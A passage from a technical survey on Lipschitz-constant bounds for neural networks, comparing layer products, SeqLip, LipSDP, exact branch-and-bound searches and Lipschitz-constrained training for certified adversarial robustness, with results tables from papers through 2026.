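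Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that no ReLU network for |x| has a layer product below 2 when the layers are measured in the largest-change norm. Their proof adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. This total is 2 for a straight line of slope 1 and 4 for |x|. A ReLU never increases the total, and a layer with constant k multiplies it by at most k, so raising it from 2 to 4 requires a layer product of at least 2. By the same count, a zigzag with slopes ±1 and n corners needs a product of at least n + 1, though its true constant is still 1.

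### SeqLip: letting every unit switch freely

Inside a cell, the slope of a ReLU network is the matrix

$$J=W_K D_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The true constant is the largest norm of J over the on-off patterns that some input produces. SeqLip, the method of Scaman and Virmaux, drops the condition that an input must produce the pattern and lets every diagonal entry take any value from 0 to 1. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound. For |x|, the slope is d₁ − d₂, whose largest absolute value is 1, so the bound is exact. It is also exact for the two diagonal layers.

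A deeper network has too many activation patterns for a joint search, so SeqLip splits the problem. The singular value decomposition writes each matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. For each matrix between two ReLU layers, SeqLip takes the square root of the stretch and assigns one copy to the layer before it and one to the layer after it. It then maximises over each ReLU layer separately and multiplies the maxima to get the bound. With up to about 20 units in a layer, a computer can try every pattern. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could compute both. A greedy search can miss the maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a guaranteed bound.

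SeqLip's advantage over the layer product can grow quickly with depth. Suppose every weight matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random. The activation pattern that maximizes the bound keeps the coordinates where the outgoing direction of one layer and the preferred direction of the next have the same sign. In high dimension, the inner product of the two unit directions over those coordinates tends to 1/π. With five weight matrices and four ReLU layers between them, SeqLip would be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times smaller than the layer product.

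Trained networks gain less. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a fine grid search over the inputs comes close to the true constant:

| Layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

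The true constant barely changes with depth up to seven layers, but each extra layer multiplies the overestimate by about 2.5 on average. SeqLip reduces the bound for the ten-layer network by a factor of eight, but it is still 144 times too large.

### LipSDP: activations as quadratic constraints

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduce LipSDP, a method that avoids the search over patterns, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. If two inputs to a ReLU differ by a, the outputs differ by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP uses only this inequality for each unit.

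Let Δx be the difference between two network inputs and Δf the difference between the outputs. The aim is to find the smallest ρ for which ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² always holds. Choose a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit i. It is enough that

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i(a_i-b_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

for all values of Δx and the bᵢ, because the sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs. The aᵢ and Δf are linear in Δx and the bᵢ, so the left-hand side is a quadratic form. It is never negative if its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. That matrix depends linearly on ρ and the weights, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is √ρ.

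For |x|, the two units have a₁ = Δx and a₂ = −Δx, and Δf = b₁ + b₂. With both weights equal to 1 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side becomes a perfect square:

$$\Delta x^2-(b_1+b_2)^2-2b_1(\Delta x-b_1)-2b_2(-\Delta x-b_2)=(\Delta x-b_1+b_2)^2\ge0 .$$

LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1, where the layer product gives 2.

Neither SeqLip nor LipSDP uses the biases, which determine where units switch. Compare two functions:

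- ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere, because its units are never on together. Its constant is 1.
- ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) has slope 2 between −1 and 1, where both units are on. Its constant is 2.

The weights are identical, so any valid bound that depends only on weights must be at least 2 for both. Kuang and colleagues prove that for a layer with d units, changing only the biases can change the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to d. In a deep network, these errors can multiply.

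Fazlyab and colleagues offer three versions, including LipSDP-Neuron, which has one weight per unit, as above, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one weight per layer and is faster but looser. On a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took about twelve minutes and LipSDP-Layer about eight. For very deep networks, the method bounds blocks of a few layers separately and multiplies the bounds, which reintroduces the layer-product error wherever two blocks meet.

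The third version, LipSDP-Network, adds a weight for every pair of units. It isn't a valid bound, although Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate version. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two tanh units that together approximate a cosine. That network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet any positive bound, however small, satisfies the program's constraints. The error is in the constraint on pairs, which requires that if one unit's input rises by more than another's, its output can't rise by less. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input rises by more, but only the second output changes. The counterexample doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, and later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained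 Networks* (2025) uses one weight per unit for this reason.

Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their bounds nearly equal the true constants of networks trained on handwritten digits. They infer this from a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of all weight matrices. That norm is a slope of a ReLU network only if some input activates every unit at once. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), so z is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product of the weights has size one million. Closeness to the naive lower bound is therefore weak evidence that the bounds are tight.

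### What NP-hardness rules out

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices. They start from a known NP-hard problem, maximising a sum of squares Σ(hᵢ·σ)² over all vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1. They then choose weights so that this sum is the squared norm of the network's gradient, with σ recording which units are on. The weights allow every on-off pattern to occur, and the sum reaches its maximum at a vector of zeros and ones, so a fast algorithm for computing the network's constant would also solve the original problem quickly.

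Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network in polynomial time. The constant of a particular network may still be easy to compute, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound in almost no time.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a stronger limit on the accuracy of fast bounds, for the 1-norm and the largest-change norm. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT has no subexponential algorithm. If the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant, where d is the size of the network's description and c is any positive number. Every fast method is therefore off by a factor almost as large as d on some networks. The proof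 builds those networks from hard graph problems, so it gives no reason to expect the same error on a trained network.

### Exact search over cells

A ReLU network has finitely many cells, and exact methods look for the steepest one without visiting all the others.

LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis, turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear constraints tie this variable to the input, which rules out on/off patterns that no input produces. These variables determine the gradient, and the solver maximises its size. The method covers bounded input regions and the 1-norm and largest-change norm, which linear constraints can express. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic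 constraints instead and obtains upper and lower bounds.

LipBaB, which Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) introduced in *LipBaB*, works for any p-norm. It is a branch-and-bound search:

1. Compute a range for each unit's input over the region of interest, and mark the unit as on, off or undecided.
2. Replace each undecided unit's slope with the interval from 0 to 1 and multiply the layers out. This gives the largest size that each entry of the slope matrix could have, and the norm of these sizes is an upper bound.
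3. Take the part of the region with the highest bound and split it where an undecided unit switches. A linear program checks that both halves contain inputs.
4. Repeat until the part with the highest bound has no undecided units. It then lies inside a single cell, so its bound is a slope that really occurs, and no other part can exceed it.

A search for the exact Lipschitz constant still gives a valid upper bound if it is stopped early. When the number of hidden units rose from 10 to 90, the initial bound rose from 1.3 to 7.2 times the exact value, and the search time rose from 0.09 to 79 seconds. Both runs covered only a small box of inputs.

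### The 2026 measurements

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the search to any piecewise linear activation, including MaxMin, which sorts units in pairs and passes on both values. The extended version reproduced the published LipBaB constants to more than ten decimals. Splittgerber then compared exact global constants with bounds that take less compute, using networks trained on a toy function and three standard tabular data sets. Below, "interval bound" means the initial bound before any splitting, and the numbers after each data set are the layer widths from input to output.

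| Network | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | Interval bound | Exact | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\|, mean of 20 | ReLU | 3.12 | 1.62 | – | 1.15 | 0.03 s |
| \|x\|, mean of 20 | GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.30 | – | 1.01 | 0.03 s |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 8.92 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 (Neuron), 1.30 (Network) | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
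| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.19 | 4.78 | unfinished (2.62) | over 12 h |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 h |
| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | 58,484 | unfinished | over 24 h |

GroupSort sorts units within groups, and MaxMin is the case with groups of two. In the unfinished wine row, the layer product and interval bound are identical to those of the smaller ReLU network, probably because of a copying error.

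In the finished runs, the layer product is between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. These networks have only two to four weight matrices, so errors can multiply over only a few layers. For MaxMin and GroupSort, Splittgerber used a generalisation of LipSDP-Neuron. The bounds from these runs and from the LipSDP-Neuron run on the wine data are between 1.03 and 1.97 times the exact constant, and none took more than 27 seconds. An exact search gains little where these bounds are tight, but it halves the bound for the abalone network with MaxMin.

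For ReLU, Splittgerber used LipSDP-Network unless stated otherwise, and its estimate fell below the exact constant twice. It gave 5,895 on the bike-sharing network, against a true value of 10,802, and 1.30 on the smaller wine network, against 1.74. Splittgerber describes the wine result as implausible and notes that the Neuron and Layer versions failed to converge on the bike-sharing data. The counterexample from Pauli and colleagues shows that LipSDP-Network can fall below the true constant even when the solver works perfectly, which is the more likely explanation for both low values. Certified radii computed from 5,895 would be 1.8 times larger than the true constant supports.

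The exact search also shows how the constant changes when one limits the inputs. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, Splittgerber restricted every input to a range around zero:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | 4.23 | 377 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |

The constant for the smallest box takes about a seventieth of the time to compute, but it is still 78% of the global one, so this network has steep cells close to the origin. The boxes are not centred on data points, so the test doesn't give the local constant around a typical wine.

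### Larger networks

For larger networks, one can only bracket the true constant between an upper bound and a lower bound, the steepest slope that a search finds. Scaman and Virmaux did this for convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. With four layers, the layer product was 174 and the steepest slope found was 25.5, a ratio of about 7. With ten layers, the layer product was 4.5 million and the steepest slope found was 108, a ratio of about 42,000. Greedy SeqLip lowered the ten-layer upper bound to 820,000. For AlexNet, the layer product was 36 million and greedy SeqLip gave 5.5 million, but Scaman and Virmaux report no lower bound for that network.

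Part of that ratio may come from the search missing steep cells. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, the same search method found a slope of 5.8, while a grid search found 17.1. Splittgerber's tests show that sampling more points doesn't reliably solve this. For the smaller wine network with ReLU, the slopes at five million grid points gave a lower bound of 1.68. That is close to the exact value of 1.74, and it already shows that the LipSDP-Network value of 1.30 is too low. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, the same number of points gave 1.63, while the exact value is 4.23.

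Jordan and Dimakis measured the same shortfall on two sets of small networks, for local constants in the largest-change norm. The largest gradient found at random points was on average 42% below the true constant for networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and 33% below it for networks trained on synthetic data. They also warn that software can return the wrong slope at a kink. For example, PyTorch returns a slope of 2 instead of 1 at zero when x is written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

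Errors of this size can't explain a ratio of 42,000. Even if the search on the ten-layer convolutional network found a slope only a tenth of the steepest, the layer product would still be about 4,000 times too large. Kuang and colleagues cite overestimates from 100 to more than 10²⁰, with the largest coming from a 100-layer network with random weights in the LipSDP paper. Overestimating by a factor of 1.6 per layer compounds to about 10²⁰ over 100 layers. Depth matters more than the number of units, so the modest ratios in the 2026 tables shouldn't be extrapolated to deep networks.

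### What an exact constant leaves untouched

Using the exact global constant removes only the error that came from approximating it. For the one-input network from the first section, with its data point at −2 and an average budget of 1, the exact constant lowers the bound on the rise in loss from 2.83 to 0.622. That is still 3.7 times the worst rise an adversary can achieve. More computation on the global constant can't close the remaining gap, which comes from the distance between the data and the steep part of the loss.

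## Certified radii for single inputs: global constants, local constants and training

With a global Lipschitz constant, one steep region shrinks the certified radius of every input, even distant ones. Researchers avoid this either by measuring the slope only near the input in question or by training networks to have no unusually steep regions. Distances are again Euclidean.

### One steep region far away

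Suppose a classifier with one input and two classes predicts the first class when the score F(x) = x + 19·ReLU(x − 10) is positive. This score is the difference between two logits, so the certified radius is |F(x)|/L, without the √2 from the multi-class formula. The score has slope 1 up to x = 10 and slope 20 beyond. At x = 1, the score is 1 and the decision boundary, at x = 0, is a distance of 1 away. The global constant of 20 certifies a radius of only 1/20 = 0.05.

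On the interval from 0 to 2, the local Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 1 at x = 1, the exact distance to the boundary. For every positive input up to 10, the global constant certifies a radius 20 times smaller than the true distance. At x = 5, for example, it certifies 0.25, while the boundary is 5 away. Beyond 10, the score exceeds the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius is too small by a factor of less than 20. At x = 12, the score is 50 and the global constant certifies 2.5, while the boundary is 12 away.

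The global Lipschitz constant of 20 is exact. The product of the layer norms is easier to compute but gives a smaller certified radius. Written as a network, F has three hidden units, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 10), with output weights 1, −1 and 19. The layers have norms √3 and √363, so the product is 33 and the radius falls to 0.03.

### Local constants

A local constant can't certify anything beyond the region where it holds. If $L_R$ is the constant on the ball of radius R around x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and |F(x)|/$L_R$. In the example, R = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5, and any R from 1 to 9 gives 1. With R = 10, the ball reaches the steep region, which raises $L_R$ and reduces the certified radius to 0.05.

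Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko proved a multi-class version of this guarantee in 2017. Let c be the predicted class, and for each rival class j let $m_j(x)=z_c(x)-z_j(x)$ be the lead over it. Let $L_j(R)$ be the largest gradient norm of that lead within distance R of x, measured in the dual norm. The prediction can't change as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\max_{R>0}\ \min\Big(R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\Big).$$

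Inside the ball, a move of length ‖δ‖ reduces the lead over class j by at most $L_j(R)\|\delta\|$, so every lead stays positive. Using a separate constant for each rival class also tightens the certificate, because $L_j(R)$ is at most √2 times the network's own constant. A class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. For example, a rival 1 point behind with constant 2 allows a radius of 0.5, while a rival 3 points behind with constant 10 allows only 0.3.

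To use this guarantee, one needs an upper bound on the gradient over a whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an explicit bound for networks with two layers. For deeper networks, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, obtain one from the range of values that each unit can take:

1. Compute an interval for each unit's input over the ball, as LipBaB does.
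2. Find the units whose upper limit is zero or less. They are off throughout the ball, so their output is constant.
3. Delete the row of weights that leads into each such unit and the column that leads out of it.
4. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never larger than the global layer product. For the three-unit network on the interval from 0 to 2, two units have inputs, −x and x − 10, that are never positive, so they drop out. The remaining weights are both 1, and the bound falls from 33 to 1, which is the exact local constant.

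Real networks gain less from this method. The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the method can prove fewer units constant in a deep network or a large ball. A unit that is on throughout the ball is linear there, but the method still multiplies the norms of the layers on either side of it, which gives the usual overestimate. Huang and colleagues therefore train the network to make the bound tighter. They cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, which makes its output constant for large inputs too, and add a loss term that rewards constant units. This lets them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

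Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. For CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to this radius can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. At this radius, Huang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin.

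In 2022, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues tightened local constants for trained networks by passing linear bounds instead of intervals through the gradient calculation. A practical drawback of all local methods is that they need a new constant for every input. A global constant needs computing only once, and the highest certified accuracies since 2022 have come from networks that use one.

### Training against the global bound

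Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its global constant small. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, supply one by adding an extra class, which means "not certified at radius ε". If the network predicts class j and $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of logit i, the extra class has the logit

$$z_\perp=\max_{i\ne j}\big(z_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

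The extra logit is the highest score any rival could reach within distance ε, plus the most the winner could lose. With logits of (4, 1, 0.5) and a Lipschitz constant of 2 for each, the extra logit is 3 at ε = 0.5, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1 it is 5, which exceeds the winning score of 4, so the network abstains. Training proceeds as usual, except that the extra class is never the correct label. The loss therefore penalises any steepness that prevents a training image from being certified. The method and the networks it produces are called GloRo.

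Leino and colleagues also prove that global constants are, in principle, no weaker than local ones. Suppose local constants certify every point of a finite set S at radius ε. Then there is another classifier g that makes the same predictions on S and whose global constant certifies all of them at radius ε. For two classes, the proof constructs g as follows:

1. Two points of S with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need to belong to both classes.
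2. Assign every location in the input space to the nearest point of S. The new decision boundary B consists of the places where the nearest points belong to different classes.
3. Let d(x) be the distance from x to B, and set g(x) = ±d(x)/ε, with the sign given by the class of the nearest point.
4. A distance to a fixed set never changes faster than x moves, and any straight path between the two classes crosses B. The global constant of g is therefore at most 1/ε.
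5. Every point of S is more than ε from B, by step 1, so |g| exceeds 1 there and the certified radius exceeds ε.

For the score F from above, with S = {−3, 1} and ε = 0.9, this gives g(x) = (x + 1)/0.9, whose boundary is at −1, halfway between the two points. The global Lipschitz constant of g certifies a radius of 2 at both points. But g and F classify inputs between −1 and 0 differently, so g's certificates don't apply to F.

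A simpler construction keeps all of F's predictions. Let g(x) be the distance from x to F's decision boundary, with the same sign as F(x). Then g has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies the full distance to the boundary. In the example, g(x) = x. The construction works for any continuous binary score that takes both signs, so using a global constant need not reduce accuracy or any certified radius.

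Leino and colleagues leave open whether training can find such a function. They add that the layer product may be too loose to certify anything even if the network's true constant is small. The theorem also covers only the points in S. A nearest-neighbour boundary can separate all the training images and still classify new images badly.

The table gives some idea of the trade-off in their experiments by comparing ordinary networks with GloRo networks, in percent of test images. "Under attack" is the accuracy after projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses gradients to search for a misclassified input within the stated radius.

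| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 99.2 | 96.9 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | GloRo | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0 |
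| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |

A successful attack proves that an input is fragile, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. All four ordinary networks have a certified accuracy of zero. On MNIST at radius 0.3, this mostly reflects a loose certificate, because the attack defeats the network on only 2.3% of the images. The CIFAR-10 network is itself fragile. The attack defeats it on 53.8% of the images, and even a perfect certificate could cover at most 31.9% of the test images.

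GloRo training lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.7 points and leaves certified accuracy 10.8 points below accuracy under attack. The computed upper bound on this network's global Lipschitz constant is 15.8. A search found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant can't be lower than that. Leino and colleagues estimate that a constant of 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so using the exact global constant would close at most about 6 of the 10.8 points. The rest must come from gentler slopes near the test images or from attacks that missed existing weaknesses. Gentler slopes are a plausible explanation, since the steepest slope found near a test image was only 3.7 on average.

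Local bounds can still improve results in practice. Huang and colleagues' 60.7% is 2.3 points above GloRo's result at the same radius. But GloRo beat an earlier training method that used local information and reached 51.3%, so the training objective can matter more than the choice of constant. GloRo also certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for that earlier method.

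Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, tighten the global bound itself, at a cost low enough for training. They use the fact that ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. For a network G·ReLU(Wx), this gives

$$L\le\tfrac12\|GW\|_2+\tfrac12\|G\|_2\|W\|_2 .$$

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so stretches that cancel each other no longer count in full. For the two-unit network that computes |x|, GW is zero and the bound is 1, which is exact. For the earlier pair of diagonal layers, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1, the bound falls only from 100 to 50.5.

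A certified accuracy also depends on the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found too many adversarial examples within that radius for the figure to be correct. Brau and colleagues also warn that the power method, the usual way to compute spectral norms, approaches the true norm from below, so stopping it too early can make the certificate invalid.

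### Networks with constant 1

One can also build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, instead of penalising a large constant. The product of these constants is then at most 1, whatever weights training produces. A common choice is an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. The Cayley transform turns any matrix A with $A^\top=-A$ into the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, so training can adjust A freely within that condition.

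Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build a layer with constant 1 from a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Such a step never moves two points further apart if it is short enough. In one dimension, a step of size h on a function f has slope 1 − h·f″(x). If f″ always lies between 0 and some number s, any h up to 2/s keeps the slope between −1 and 1. Their layer is

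$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b).$$

With W = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a constant of exactly 1.

A network can still represent complicated functions when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a closed and bounded region. Whether this also holds for functions with several outputs is an open question.

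The distances these networks certify can still be smaller than the true distance, partly because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the network's constant here too. For example, diag(1, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 1) has a constant of 0.5, but the product of the two layers' constants is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that stacking many such layers can shrink differences between inputs too much.

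The slope may also be below 1 for part of the way between the input and the boundary, even if it reaches 1 elsewhere. For example, a binary score that equals x/2 up to x = 1 and x − ½ beyond has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. At x = 2, the certified radius is 1.5, but the boundary is 2 away, because the score falls at only half the maximum rate between x = 1 and x = 0.

The gap disappears if the gradient has length exactly 1 all the way to the boundary. If we start from an input with a positive score s and move in the direction in which the score falls fastest, the score drops by 1 per unit of distance, so we reach the boundary after a distance of s. The boundary can't be closer, because the Lipschitz constant is 1. The score is then the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to have this property signed-distance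 classifiers. For these classifiers, the certified radius equals the length of the smallest successful attack.

Leino and colleagues' function g is the signed distance to the nearest-neighbour boundary, divided by ε. F(x) = x is also a signed distance, but it stops being one when the term 19·ReLU(x − 10) is added. Using a signed distance makes the certificate exact but does not move the boundary away from the data. If the boundary runs close to most images, the classifier is fragile and its small certified radii are correct.

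### Certified accuracy in 2026

Until recently, networks with Lipschitz constant 1 were small, and making them larger helped little. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train such networks with up to two billion parameters. They update the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each one by a matrix close to a rotation at every step. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to correct the small errors that accumulate.

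LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

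The table gives the results in percent. In the "extra data" rows, the training set also included images from a generative model, and the network has 512 million parameters. The other rows use a network with 256 million parameters.

| Data | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
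| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, extra data | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter network has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A separate network trained for radius 1 has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1.

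LipNeXt's lead is smaller on CIFAR-10. The previous best network came from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Their loss function puts less weight on images whose margin is already large enough, leaving more of the network's limited capacity for the others. With extra data and 68 million parameters, their network reached 78.3% at 36/255 and 54.5% at 108/255. LipNeXt is ahead by 3.4 and 1.3 points, respectively.

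On CIFAR-10 with extra data, Hu and colleagues report 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy. They don't report accuracy under attack, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 11-point gap is real fragility.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, report both figures for the same CIFAR-10 networks. They compare networks trained with various fixed limits L on the layer product, and they also propose Lipschitz scaling training (LiST), which adjusts L during training. After each pass through the data, LiST compares the network's predicted probabilities with how often its predictions are correct. It lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises L if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

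Lowering L after training wouldn't help. Dividing all logits by 2 halves the constant but also halves every margin, so each certified radius stays the same. The limit matters because it changes what the network learns. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and its radius is 0.5, more than three times the certified radius of 36/255:

| Network | Accuracy | Under attack, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 36/255 |
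|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, larger margins | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

The certificate for the network with L = 128 is clearly loose. About a third of the test images withstand AutoAttack at radius 0.5, and an image that is robust at 0.5 is also robust at 0.141. Yet the certificate covers fewer than 1% of the test images at radius 0.141. AutoAttack may miss some weaknesses, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large.

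The margin formula suggests why the certificate fails. At L = 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of √2 × 128 × 0.141, or about 25.6. With two classes, cross-entropy is already below 0.002 at a margin of 6.4, so larger margins barely reduce the loss. At L = 1, the same radius requires a margin of only 0.2, but the limit is so low that the network classifies only 63.1% of the images correctly. Among the fixed limits shown, L = 4 gives the highest certified accuracy.

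LiST's automatic choice of L gives well-calibrated probabilities, but not the most robust network. The version in the last row is trained to give the correct class a larger lead, which raises certified accuracy by 28.5 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.7. The 34.5% certified accuracy for standard LiST is uncertain, because another experiment by Chiron and colleagues with the same final L gives about 25%. Both figures are below the 43.3% of inputs that withstand the stronger attack, so the certificate is loose here too.

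At radius 0.5, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for nearly every image the ordinary network had classified correctly, so no tighter bound can certify those images at that radius. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, leaves 61.9% of images correctly classified under the same attack, more than for any Lipschitz network in the table. The adversarially trained network has no certificate, so a stronger attack could still lower that figure.

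## Losses and layers that level off

A Lipschitz constant bounds a function's change by a straight line, so doubling the distance doubles the permitted change. But many parts of a classifier can change only by a limited amount. Sigmoids and softmax return values between 0 and 1, normalising layers return vectors of limited length, and several losses have a maximum. A curved bound that levels off with the function is tighter than the line, but how much tighter depends on where the function flattens.

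### Confident predictions

With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^{−m}), where m is the logit of the true class minus the other logit. Its slope in m is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true class. When p = 0.99, the slope is −0.01, so a small drop in m raises the loss by about a hundredth of that drop.

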